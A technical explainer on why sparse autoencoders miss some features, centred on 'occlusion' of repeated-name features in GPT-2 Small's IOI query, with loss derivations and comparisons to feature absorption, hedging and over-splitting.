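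Dorrell also generalises the λ/2 threshold. In the notation used here, an additional latent can lower the loss if the error term of any activation is longer than λ/2, which is 0.5 at λ = 1. On the Mary-and-John prompt, an SAE with latents only for the answers leaves an error of length 2.35, so adding a latent for John would lower the loss a great deal. Separate latents for both names leave an error of 0.71, so pair latents can still improve on them. A pair latent leaves exactly 0.5, so adding another latent cannot lower the loss further.

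Even the largest SAE in the grid, with 8,192 latents, is much too small for 46,440 pairs, though it has ample room for 432 separate latents.

The calculation also implies that every name should get its own latent before any pair does. John is the repeated name in one prompt out of 216, so a latent for him reduces the loss by an average of 3.24/216, or 0.015, per prompt. A latent for Mary with John reduces it by a further 1.18, but only on one prompt in 46,440, which averages about 0.000025 per prompt, some 600 times less. If training found the lowest loss in this simplified setting, nearly every S name should have a latent. Either the calculation must leave something out, or training must fail to reach the better solution.

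### Partial pair latents

Suppose the SAE has all 432 separate latents and uses the other 7,760 for pairs of names. The pair latents cover 17% of the prompts, and the separate latents stay off on those prompts. John's latent then has a precision of 1, a recall of about 0.83 and an F1 of 0.91. Its F1 would fall below 0.5 only if pair latents covered more than two thirds of John's prompts. Doing this for every name would take about 31,000 pair latents, and it would lower the F1 of the IO latents as much as that of the S latents.

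A latent can also be specific to a pair in a weaker sense, writing John's vector but firing only when the answer is one of certain names. Four such latents, each covering a quarter of the possible answers, give exactly the same loss as one latent for John. But each has a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4, so John would count as missing in the grid. Splitting every S name this way takes only 864 latents, few enough for even a fairly small SAE.

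This could explain how S disappears from the F1 count while the SAE still reconstructs the query well. It doesn't explain why S is affected and IO isn't, because dividing Mary's prompts by the repeated name wouldn't change the loss either.

### Interference and explaining away

Interference affects shorter vectors more, as the earlier calculation with random vectors showed. The IO vectors have length 2.6 and the S vectors 2.3. Along the direction of John's S vector, an IO vector typically adds or subtracts 14% of that vector's length, compared with 11% for an S vector along the direction of Mary's IO vector.

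Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that such overlaps are only part of interference. They measure interference by multiplying the cosine between two latents' decoder vectors by how often the latents fire together and by the average product of their values when they do. By this measure, the latents for Mary and John hardly interfere on average, since the two names appear together in one prompt out of 46,440. But whenever John's latent fires, the query also contains some indirect object name, so a different vector interferes with it on almost every prompt.

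Costa and Tolooshams show several ways an SAE can accommodate this interference. It can make the decoder vectors of latents that fire together more nearly perpendicular, change the encoder's bias or scale, or use an encoder direction that differs from the decoder's. In their experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, SAEs with fewer of these options relied more on perpendicular decoder vectors. But a bias can subtract only the average interference, so the part that varies between IO names remains. Their analysis also takes the set of active latents as given, so it doesn't determine which features get a latent.

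An encoder direction perpendicular to all 431 other name vectors would remove the interference from John's latent completely. But in 64 dimensions, a direction can be perpendicular to at most 63 linearly independent vectors.

A method that searches for the best combination of features doesn't need such a direction. Suppose Mary's vector has a cosine of 0.5 with John's, and on a prompt with Mary but not John, the activation extends 1.3 along John's direction. Once the search has established that Mary is present, it can subtract her contribution and find that no evidence for John remains, which is called explaining away. An SAE's encoder computes all its latents from the original activation in one pass, so it can't subtract Mary's contribution before computing John's latent. Even if the SAE has learned Mary's vector perfectly, she interferes with the encoder for John as much as before.

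Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, illustrate this with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof makes rain more likely, which makes the sprinkler less likely, even though the roof is not direct evidence about the sprinkler. They prove that a standard encoder can't fully capture this. The proof assumes that features are independently on or off and that the activation is the sum of the active features' vectors plus Gaussian noise. If a feature's vector is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's vector, no function of a single fixed projection, including a ReLU encoder's, gives the exact probability that the feature is present. TopK is an exception because whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents.

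The theorem doesn't quantify how far the best single projection is from the exact answer, and it applies to both long and short vectors. In artificial data with known features, Vafaii and colleagues found that interactions between latents mattered more as overlap increased. A model that infers its latents step by step recovered fewer of the true directions when they removed these interactions.

A better encoder may not be enough, however. Vafaii and colleagues cite a controlled experiment from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that kept an SAE's learned decoder vectors but replaced its encoder with an iterative search. Recovery remained poor because the decoder vectors were wrong. If S names in L10H0 are missing for the same reason, the cause must be how the SAE learns its decoder vectors.

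### The order of learning

An SAE trained by gradient descent learns large and frequent features faster. Vafaii and colleagues prove this for frequency, showing that when the inferred latents are held fixed, the size of the updates to an isolated feature's vector scales with the probability that the feature is present. Magnitude doesn't appear as a separate factor in their result because their latents are either on or off.

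In an SAE with decoder vectors of length 1, a feature's magnitude does affect how fast it is learned. If the decoder vector is at an angle θ to the feature, the part of the gradient that turns it towards the feature has size $2fm\sin\theta$. The rate of learning is therefore proportional to $p f m$. At λ = 1, with each latent at its best value, $fm$ is 5.46 for the larger feature and 4.14 for the smaller, so the SAE learns the larger one about 1.3 times as fast. Adam, an optimiser commonly used for SAEs, rescales the gradients and could reduce this difference.

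A difference of 1.3 in speed would only delay the S latents, unless learning some features first makes it harder to learn the others. At the start of training, each latent points in a random direction and may respond weakly to several names in both roles. The gradients from IO names are stronger, so more of these latents may come to represent IO. If the remaining latents have settled on mixtures of S names by then, training could get stuck.

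*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of such a trap. An SAE has two latents, and only the one with the larger value can fire. Each input contains one of two perpendicular features. In the trap, the first latent fires for both features and outputs half of each, whichever is present, while the second latent never fires. This solution has a loss of 1, while the correct one has a loss of 0. Yet the gradient is zero for both the encoder and the decoder, so gradient descent stays there.

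Another of Dorrell's results bears on whether an SAE could leave John in the error term permanently. He derives conditions under which no small change to the existing latents would lower the loss. For one missing name, we can find the condition directly. Suppose Mary's latent begins to fire with a tiny value ε on prompts where John is present and Mary isn't. The penalty rises by λε, and the squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon n \cos\theta$, where $n$ is the length of John's vector and θ is its angle to Mary's decoder vector. The loss therefore falls only if

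$$\cos\theta > \frac{\lambda}{2n},$$

which is 0.22 for a length of 2.3 and λ = 1. As long as no latent overlaps with John's vector by more than that, small adjustments to latents that are off won't bring him in, even though a new latent for him would save 3.24 each time it fired.

With random directions, about nine of the 216 IO latents would exceed this limit for any given S name. If that name is John, the gradient would push those latents to fire on John as well as on their own names. A weaker penalty lowers the limit, and at λ = 0.2 more than a third of the latents would exceed it. This mixing would also lower the F1 scores of IO latents, and in the grid the share of IO names with a latent falls as λ decreases from 1.0. The match is only qualitative, because Makelov and colleagues normally rescale their activations, so λ = 0.2 in the grid may not correspond to λ = 0.2 here.

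There is also evidence that training does not simply get stuck in a poor solution. Makelov and colleagues' basic training recipe re-initialises dead latents every 500 passes over the data, which gives an SAE repeated chances to learn a missing name. But a randomly placed latent usually overlaps a little with several S names, so it might become another mixture of them.

One experiment would show whether the learning process or the objective causes occlusion. Makelov and colleagues already have a supervised dictionary for the L10H0 query, so they could use its vectors as the initial decoder of an SAE, fit the encoder first, and then train everything as usual. If the S latents remained and the final loss was lower than that of an SAE trained from scratch, ordinary training must be failing to find a better solution. If the S latents became mixtures while the loss fell, the objective, together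 with what a one-pass encoder can compute, would favour occlusion.

### Competition for places in a TopK SAE

A TopK SAE has no λ, so the threshold and the shrinkage disappear. The best latent value for an isolated feature is its full magnitude $m$, which reduces the loss by $m^2$, or 6.76 and 5.29 for the two features in the example. Instead, a latent stays active only if its value is among the $k$ largest.

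With separate latents and $k = 1$, the SAE has to drop one of the two names on every prompt. Dropping John leaves an error of 5.29 and dropping Mary leaves an error of 6.76, so training favours keeping Mary, the larger feature. With $k = 2$, the SAE can represent both names without error, and pair latents no longer have an advantage.

Makelov and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs with $k$ set to 3, 6, 12 and 24. The query has three attributes, so even $k = 3$ leaves room for S. But TopK keeps the latents with the largest values, and a latent for another IO name also activates on Mary if its vector is similar to Mary's. If the cosine between the two vectors exceeds about 0.88, Mary alone gives this latent a value above 2.3, which ranks it above John's latent. With a small $k$, a few such latents could push John's out of the top $k$. Random directions in 64 dimensions are almost never that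 similar, so this could happen only if the real IO vectors form tight clusters.

Repeating the L10H0 grid with TopK SAEs would help isolate the effect of the L1 penalty. If the penalty causes occlusion, whether through pair latents or otherwise, TopK SAEs with $k = 3$ should find many more S names than the L1 SAEs do. If they find equally few, the cause is probably something both types of SAE share, such as interference or the order of learning.

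### What the recovery theorems cover

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 state which features an SAE will recover. They make different simplifying assumptions about the SAE or the data, and the L10H0 query violates some of them.

Tang and colleagues derive the result closest to the savings formula. They show that when features are very sparse, the loss is approximately a weighted sum of the errors on individual features. Each feature's weight is the probability that it is present alone, multiplied by its mean squared value. Their analysis has no L1 penalty, so the weight contains $m^2$ where the savings formula has $(m - \lambda/2)^2$. If both features were equally frequent, missing the one of length 2.6 would add 1.28 times as much to the loss as missing the one of length 2.3.

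For $n$ features, the approximation requires each to be present in at most $1/n$ of the inputs. Each of the 432 name features is present in 1/216 of the inputs, twice the limit. The theorem's bound on the approximation error is then four times the largest squared error on any input, which is more than the largest possible loss. A more basic problem is that no IOI query contains a name alone, so every weight in the formula would be zero.

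*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) derives an exact optimal solution for an SAE that uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder and has no biases or L1 penalty. The solution applies when features are independent and identically distributed and the vectors of different features never have a positive dot product. In one example, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the vectors of the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The first feature is intact because no other vector overlaps with its own, but the larger of the two opposed features shrinks to a fifth of its value and the smaller vanishes.

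This resembles occlusion, since the larger of two overlapping features suppresses the smaller. But in the example, the activation contains only the difference between the two opposed features, so no encoder could recover both values. In L10H0, by contrast, S is linearly present. Cui and colleagues also prove that an SAE with enough latents recovers every feature as sparsity becomes extreme, because then at most one feature is present at a time. A query that always contains two names can't meet that condition.

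*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a theorem in which frequency alone determines the order of recovery. An SAE that is too small for all the features recovers the most common ones. A feature is guaranteed to be recovered if its frequency is large enough compared with the total frequency of the features that don't fit. The theorem assumes that the SAE's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible and that its sparsity matches that of the data. It also assumes that the values of active features vary over a common range, which leaves little room for differences in magnitude.

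They tested the theory on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, and the more common features were more likely to persist. This agrees with Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data, but frequency can't account for a difference between IO and S, because they are equally frequent.

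In a second theorem, Peng and colleagues prove that if the strengths of the features vary enough, no other set of latents can describe the activations exactly with fewer active at a time. Pair latents can do this in the simplified model, with one active latent per prompt instead of two, because the model adds each name's vector at a fixed strength. All prompts with Mary as the answer and John as the repeated name therefore give the same activation. If the strengths of Mary and John varied independently, the activations would spread over a plane, and no single decoder vector could fit them all. Measuring how much the strengths vary in the real queries would show how strongly training favours pair latents.

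Dorrell's conditions apply to any set of activations, however the data arise. But they are necessary, not sufficient, and they ignore the encoder by giving each activation the best possible latent values. Trained SAEs may still come close to meeting them. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small, he found no violation of the pairwise condition among 14 million pairs of latents. In the simplified query, this condition allows separate latents for IO and S, since John is sometimes present and sometimes absent while Mary's latent is off. The condition on error terms also allows an SAE without S latents, provided the overlaps stay below the limit. The theory therefore doesn't rule out training ending in either solution, although the one with S latents has a much lower loss.

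## How does occlusion differ from absorption, hedging and over-splitting?

A concept can lack a clean latent for reasons unrelated to the length of its vector. Feature absorption, feature hedging and over-splitting also lower F1 scores, and researchers have studied their causes in artificial data where every feature is known. We can therefore check whether those causes are present in the L10H0 query.

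### How a specific latent absorbs a general feature

Absorption happens when features form a hierarchy, in which a child feature never appears without its parent. For example, "starts with S" is the parent of "short", because the word "short" always starts with S, but other words do too.

Suppose the two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the SAE has a latent for each. On the word "short", both latents fire at about 1, so the penalty is 2λ. The penalty falls if the decoder vector of the "short" latent turns to write both features and the encoder of the "starts with S" latent subtracts the "short" direction, which keeps that latent off on this word. The "short" latent then reconstructs the whole activation alone. Its decoder vector has length 1, so it has to fire at √2, and the penalty is 1.41λ. The reconstruction is as good as before on every word.

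Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that it lowers the loss. Write $p$ for the parent's vector and $c$ for the child's. They consider a family of SAEs with encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$ that depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

$$e_1 = p - \delta c,\quad d_1 = p,\qquad e_2 = c,\quad d_2 = c + \delta p .$$

At δ = 0 each latent has its own feature, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. On the activation $p + c$, the first latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the second at 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)p + c + \delta p = p + c$, which is exact for every δ. The two latent values sum to $2-\delta$, so the penalty always falls as absorption increases. In the proof, $d_2$ can grow longer than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the sum becomes $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls as δ increases, from 2 to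 1.41.

Pair latents in the IOI query reduce the sparsity penalty in the same way, but the SAE needs an extra latent for every pair of names. In a hierarchy it needs no extra latents, because the child never occurs without the parent.

### The first-letter experiment

To test whether this happens in real language models, Chanin and colleagues used a task with obvious correct labels, identifying a word's first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a few solved examples followed by a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:". They took the activation at the new word from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then compared the probe with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it. The SAEs came from the public Gemma Scope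 collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

Latent 6510 in a layer-3 SAE looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, does. Latent 1085's decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the S probe's direction.

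Ablating latent 1085 on "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when the experimenters first removed the S direction from the latent. So the SAE still held the information that "short" starts with S, and that information still affected the output, but it was in a latent that seems to be about something else.

Chanin and colleagues measured this pattern. They count a word as absorbed if the probe identifies its letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter are off, and one other latent clearly has the largest ablation effect. That latent must also point at least slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

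Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates, while the layer made no obvious difference. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including some trained for the study on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. These included TopK SAEs.

The rates depend on thresholds that the experimenters chose by inspecting the data. The measure also misses words where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly, so it probably underestimates absorption. It stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

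### Controlling which features occur together

The letter experiment can't show that the hierarchy causes absorption, because every first letter is a parent of the words that begin with it. Chanin and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from four features, represented by perpendicular unit vectors in 50 dimensions. One feature was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on these activations.

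When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The experimenters then made one of the rare features appear only when the common one was present, without changing how often either occurred. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent output the vectors for both features. The latents for the other two features remained perfect. Since only the co-occurrence had changed, it must have caused the failure.

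Absorption became partial when the parent's magnitude varied slightly. An absorbing latent writes parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't match these variations, and the parent's latent has to correct for them. With the child present, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's magnitude was 1.0, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. A weaker form of absorption also appeared when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy.

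### Hedging between correlated features

Absorption requires the SAE to have a separate latent for each feature. If the SAE has room for only one of the features, it may mix part of the other into that feature's latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this in an SAE with one latent, trained on two perpendicular features of length 1.

In the hierarchical version, the child is present 20% of the time when the parent is. A latent that writes only the parent leaves out the child in those cases, so its average squared error is 0.20 per firing. If we ignore the penalty and the offsets, the best direction for a single latent that reads and writes with the same vector contains 0.24 units of the child for every unit of the parent. This reduces the average error to 0.15. The trained SAE learned nearly the same direction, with the child's share about a quarter of the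 parent's in both the encoder and the decoder. Unlike absorption, hedging changes the latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, and it is caused by the squared error rather than the penalty.

Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. When the second feature could appear alone but was more likely to appear with the first, the latent contained some of the second feature at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. This mixture makes the latent fire when only the second feature is present, which a strong L1 penalty discourages. When the two features tended not to appear together, the latent contained a negative amount of the second. A stronger penalty didn't help, because a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often.

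With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in the two cases without a hierarchy, even at the lower coefficient. Hedging between features that are correlated but not hierarchical therefore happens because the SAE has too few latents.

Real language models have far more features than anyone can list, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, while also training an unextended copy on the same text. An old latent that had been hedging should lose the part that belongs to a feature that now has its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder vectors had moved along the directions of the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

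In tests on Gemma-2-2B with SAEs of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but it was still above zero in the widest SAE. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

Absorption and hedging are hard to solve together because a narrower SAE has less absorption but more hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which force small groups of latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, also reduce absorption but increase hedging.

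### Over-splitting and the two-Gaussian model

An SAE can also have too many latents for a concept. For example, Makelov and colleagues found ten or more Pos latents in the L10H0 query. Each fired on a small set of prompts that had the same order of names, and the sets hardly overlapped, so each latent had low recall and therefore a low F1.

Splitting isn't always harmful. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words beginning with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l", each with an easily recognisable meaning. The Pos latents had no such meaning. But SAEs trained from different random starting points, or on different sets of prompts, split Pos in ways more alike than chance would predict, so the split wasn't simply an accident of training.

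Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. Each activation is one of two opposite vectors, $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, chosen with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise:

$$a = \pm\mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert\mu\rVert = 2, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{100}) .$$

The two groups are easy to tell apart, since the sign of the component along $\mu$ identifies the correct group more than 95% of the time. A human would want one latent for each group. An SAE with only two latents did learn this solution for λ between 1 and 3.

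They then compared the best such pair with an SAE whose 1,000 latents used directions drawn at random from the data. The random SAE had a lower total loss at every λ they examined, up to about 7, where the two ideal latents hardly fire. The comparison estimates the loss for unlimited data, so overfitting can't explain the random SAE's lower loss. When they trained SAEs with many latents on this data, many of the latents also stayed active.

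The noise explains why, since it accounts for 100 of the activations' average squared length of 104, and $\mu$ accounts for only 4. Two latents along $\mu$ can't bring the squared error below 99, because they can't reconstruct anything in the other 99 directions. A thousand latents can reconstruct some of the noise while also indicating the group. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't treat over-splitting as necessarily a failure of the SAE. A binary attribute that is obvious to us may not belong to the best sparse description of the activations.

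### The failures side by side

| Failure | Trigger | Where the concept's direction goes | Effect of a wider SAE | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A larger concept in the same activation (the proposed cause) | Not established: shared latents or the error term | Small improvement | Clean latents for one concept, few or none for the other |
| Absorption | A hierarchy of features | Into the decoders of more specific latents | Makes it worse | A general latent is off in particular cases where a probe detects the concept |
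| Hedging | Correlated features and too few latents | Into the latent of the correlated feature | Reduces it | One latent's encoder and decoder both contain part of a second feature |
| Over-splitting | A dense binary concept with much variation around its two values | Across many latents | Provides more latents to split into | Many latents, each firing on a small set of prompts with the same value |

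In L10H0, the effect of width counts against both absorption and hedging. If absorption were hiding the repeated names, their share should fall as the SAE grows, but at λ = 1.0 it rose slightly. If hedging were responsible, the names should get latents once the SAE is wide enough, but most S names still had none in the largest SAEs.

### Why co-occurrence doesn't explain the missing names

Occlusion differs most clearly from absorption and hedging in that IO and S vary almost independently in the task, where the only restriction is that the two names must differ. Knowing that Mary is the answer raises the probability that John is the repeated name from 1/216 to 1/215, a correlation of about 0.00002. The strongest correlation between the roles is −0.005, between a name being IO and the same name being S. In the hedging experiments without a hierarchy, the correlations work out to about 0.13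 and −0.11, more than twenty times as strong.

There is no hierarchy between the roles either, because no answer implies a particular repeated name. A latent for Mary as the answer can't absorb John's vector the way the "short" latent absorbs "starts with S". John is the repeated name in only 1 of every 215 prompts where Mary is the answer, so the latent would wrongly add John's vector on the other 214.

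Features may form hierarchies within a role. For example, GPT-2 Small might represent both "the repeated name is male" and "the repeated name is John". But in absorption, the general latent fails to fire on some of its cases while the specific latent fires on all of its own, whereas in L10H0 the specific latents are missing.

Any weak dependence that remains also affects both roles equally, because every prompt has exactly one name as the answer (IO) and a different one as the repeated name (S). It therefore can't by itself explain why most IO names have a latent and most S names don't.

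In a similar case from the hedging experiments, the two features were independent, and the single latent wrote the first feature correctly and contained none of the second. The decoder offset contained the second feature's average, which was its vector at a strength of 0.2, the probability that the feature was present. We should therefore expect that if an SAE has no latents for S, its IO latents will contain almost no S. The average S vector would be in the offset, and what distinguishes John from Tom would be in the error term or in latents that several names share.

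This argument depends on the artificial prompts. In ordinary text, most concepts are correlated with others and many form hierarchies. An SAE trained on such text could miss a smaller concept through absorption, hedging or occlusion, and we couldn't tell which from a difference in magnitude alone.

### Where the categories overlap

In a strict hierarchy, magnitude can't determine which of two features absorbs the other. If the parent has length $P$, the child has length $C$, and their vectors are perpendicular, merging them reduces the sum of the latent values by $P + C - \sqrt{P^2 + C^2}$, apart from shrinkage. Swapping the two lengths doesn't change this reduction. However long the child's vector is, its latent absorbs the parent because the child never appears without the parent.

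When each feature sometimes appears alone, the answer does depend on the features' magnitudes. Suppose the SAE has one latent for each of the perpendicular features in the earlier example, with magnitudes 2.6 and 2.3 and λ = 1. If one latent represents the combination by itself, the loss falls by 1.18 whenever both features are present. But when that latent's own feature appears alone, the loss rises by 2.19 if it is the smaller feature and 2.32 if it is the larger, because the latent's decoder vector now points partly towards the other feature.

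So if both features appear alone equally often, the loss is slightly lower when the smaller feature's latent takes over. The difference is about 6%, and a similar difference in how often they appear alone would cancel it.

This would also produce the opposite of what happened in L10H0. The smaller feature's latent would still fire whenever its feature was present, but the larger feature's latent would be off whenever both features were present, so the larger feature would have the lower F1.

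No published experiment seems to hold the co-occurrence of two features fixed while varying the ratio of their magnitudes. The main artificial datasets for absorption and hedging give all features the same average length. In the letter experiment, Chanin and colleagues compared absorption rates across widths, sparsity levels and layers, but not across vector lengths. The test would be easy to run in their four-feature model.

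In a narrow SAE, occlusion and hedging could be two stages of one failure. First, there are too few latents for every feature to get its own, and the savings formula from the previous section favours features that are large or frequent. In the hierarchical hedging experiment, both features had the same length, and the latent went mainly to the more frequent one. If they had instead been equally frequent but different in length, the latent might have gone mainly to the longer one. Correlation would then determine whether the feature without its own latent is mixed into the other feature's latent or left in the error term.

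The distinction from absorption is less clear for pair latents. When a pair latent fires, the separate latents for its two names can switch off, just as the "starts with S" latent does on "short". The SAE has in effect created a hierarchy that isn't in the data.

Over-splitting could partly explain the L10H0 result, since it occurs in the same query. The ten or so latents for Pos are too few to use up an SAE with thousands of latents. But S could be over-split too, and the F1 count can't distinguish over-split latents from latents that several names share. Reporting precision and recall separately could distinguish them, because over-split latents have high precision and low recall, and shared latents have the reverse. Makelov and colleagues don't give these figures for the training grid, so we don't know whether the missing names were over-split or share latents.

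## Does occlusion occur beyond the first case?

A direct test for occlusion requires a concept known to be in the activation, evidence that the model uses it, measurements of its magnitude and that of a larger concept, and an SAE trained on those activations. The work on L10H0 had all four, but each of the other lines of evidence lacks at least one.

| Evidence | Concepts known in advance | Model uses them | Magnitude | SAE trained |
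|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations | Yes | No model involved | Set by the experimenter | Yes |
| Networks trained to compute chosen features | Yes | Yes | Measured as a share of variance | No |
| Language models with labelled sentences | Yes | Partly tested | Not measured | Yes |
| Crosscoders | No | Partly tested | Compared between two models | Yes, on two models jointly |

### Artificial data with known features

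In artificial data, the experimenter chooses the features, so it is clear which ones an SAE has missed. But no model uses these features, so the experiments can't show whether SAEs miss important ones.

Korznikov and colleagues, whose SAEs recovered mainly the most frequent features, also made a version of their data in which all 3,200 features were equally likely to occur, each in about 0.6% of activations, and had strengths drawn from the same distribution. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while the other three types of SAE recovered almost none. One of these, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of activations instead of in each one, recovered 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore miss nearly all the features even when none is larger or more common than the rest.

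TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% when only the feature probabilities changed, which isolates the effect of frequency. This data can't isolate the effect of magnitude, because all features had the same average magnitude. TopK's success may also be specific to such simple data. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts were competitive with a fully trained one on the usual benchmarks.

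*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives features different average magnitudes. It generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. The mean magnitude falls from 5.0 for the first feature to 4.0 for the last, and the probability of occurring falls from 0.4 to 0.0005, apparently in the same order, so the most common features would also have the largest mean magnitudes.

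Frequency matters far more than magnitude in this design. Between the first feature and the last, the firing probability changes by a factor of 800, while the squared magnitude changes by a factor of only 1.6. Without an L1 penalty, the squared magnitude is the amount by which a latent reduces the loss each time it fires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report averages over all latents, so their results don't show how recovery depends on frequency or magnitude.

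*SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains 35 such SAEs and assumes that they learn roughly the first 4,096 features. Even if they learn exactly those features, magnitude is unlikely to be the reason. If mean magnitude declines evenly along the list of features, it varies by only about 5% across the first 4,096.

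Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave the magnitudes of all features the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, so that each feature was sometimes strong and sometimes weak. As this variation increased, the decoder vectors matched the true directions better, but the F1 scores fell for every type of SAE. The researchers suggest that strong occurrences make a feature's direction easier to find, while weak ones are hard to tell apart from the overlap with other features.

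This partly supports the interference explanation of occlusion. An SAE can learn the right direction and still fail to detect the feature when it is weak. But here the strength varies between occurrences of one feature, whereas in L10H0 it varies between two groups of features. Part of the fall in F1 may also come from how the benchmark counts occurrences. It counts a feature as present even when its sampled strength is negative and is set to zero, which happens about a third of the time at a standard deviation of 10. No method could detect those cases.

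The benchmark also compares SAEs with linear probes, a comparison that is missing for the S names in L10H0. For each of the 4,096 most frequent features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe and chose the threshold that gave the best F1. The probes averaged 0.974, so good linear detectors existed, but the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Hedging probably accounts for part of the gap, since these SAEs have only one latent for every four features and many features are correlated.

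The software behind the benchmark accepts any distribution of probabilities and magnitudes. An experimenter could make all features equally common, remove the correlations and hierarchies, and give half the features a larger magnitude. An SAE of the recommended size trains in 15–20 minutes on one high-end GPU, so a grid of 30 would take less than half a day. Among the datasets discussed here, only the random vectors of Makelov and colleagues differ in length between features while frequency stays fixed.

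### Equally used features with unequal variance

Occlusion could be common only if networks often represent equally important features with quite different magnitudes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this by training networks to compute several features at once, each with its own output.

In the basic experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features. The easy one was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were independent, and each was present half the time. After training, the network got both right on every test example.

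Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, using a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives the shares as over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. Both features have the same role at this layer, since the network only has to output one binary answer for each.

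A feature that is present half the time and adds a vector of length $m$ contributes $m^2/4$ to the variance, so a tenfold difference in variance between two such features means that one vector is about 3.2 times as long as the other. Ordinary training can therefore produce a much larger gap in length than the one that accompanied occlusion in L10H0, where the IO vectors were only slightly longer than the S vectors.

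The network did use the smaller vector. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activation patterns with and without a feature and added multiples of it to the activations. A large enough multiple reversed the network's answer for that feature on every test example. The other answer stayed the same unless they moved the activations extremely far along the hard direction. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller change than reversing the other answer. The later layer must therefore respond more strongly to each unit of length along the hard direction, which makes up for the shorter vector.

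The order of learning explains part of the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The rest of the gap seems to come from the different ways a network can compute a hard feature. The network may represent several intermediate results in separate directions, and a regression on the final answer misses much of their variance. When the experimenters counted the variance explained by all patterns of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap vanished. This suggests that an SAE may lack a clean latent for a concept for a reason other than magnitude. If the network spreads the concept over several directions, the SAE has no single vector to learn.

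Features present in 10% of the data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. A rarer feature explains less variance even when its vector is the same length, so this result doesn't show that the rarer features had shorter vectors. A feature with probability $p$ and vector length $m$ contributes $p(1-p)m^2$ to the variance, so lowering $p$ from 50% to 10% cuts its contribution by a factor of 2.8. To predict what an SAE will learn, researchers would have to report length and frequency separately.

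Similar inequalities appeared in transformers. When a transformer gave its answers in sequence, features it reported earlier explained more variance near the output than those it reported later. In sentences generated from a grammar, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity has many more possible values. A difference in the number of possible values can't explain the gap in L10H0, where IO and S have the same 216.

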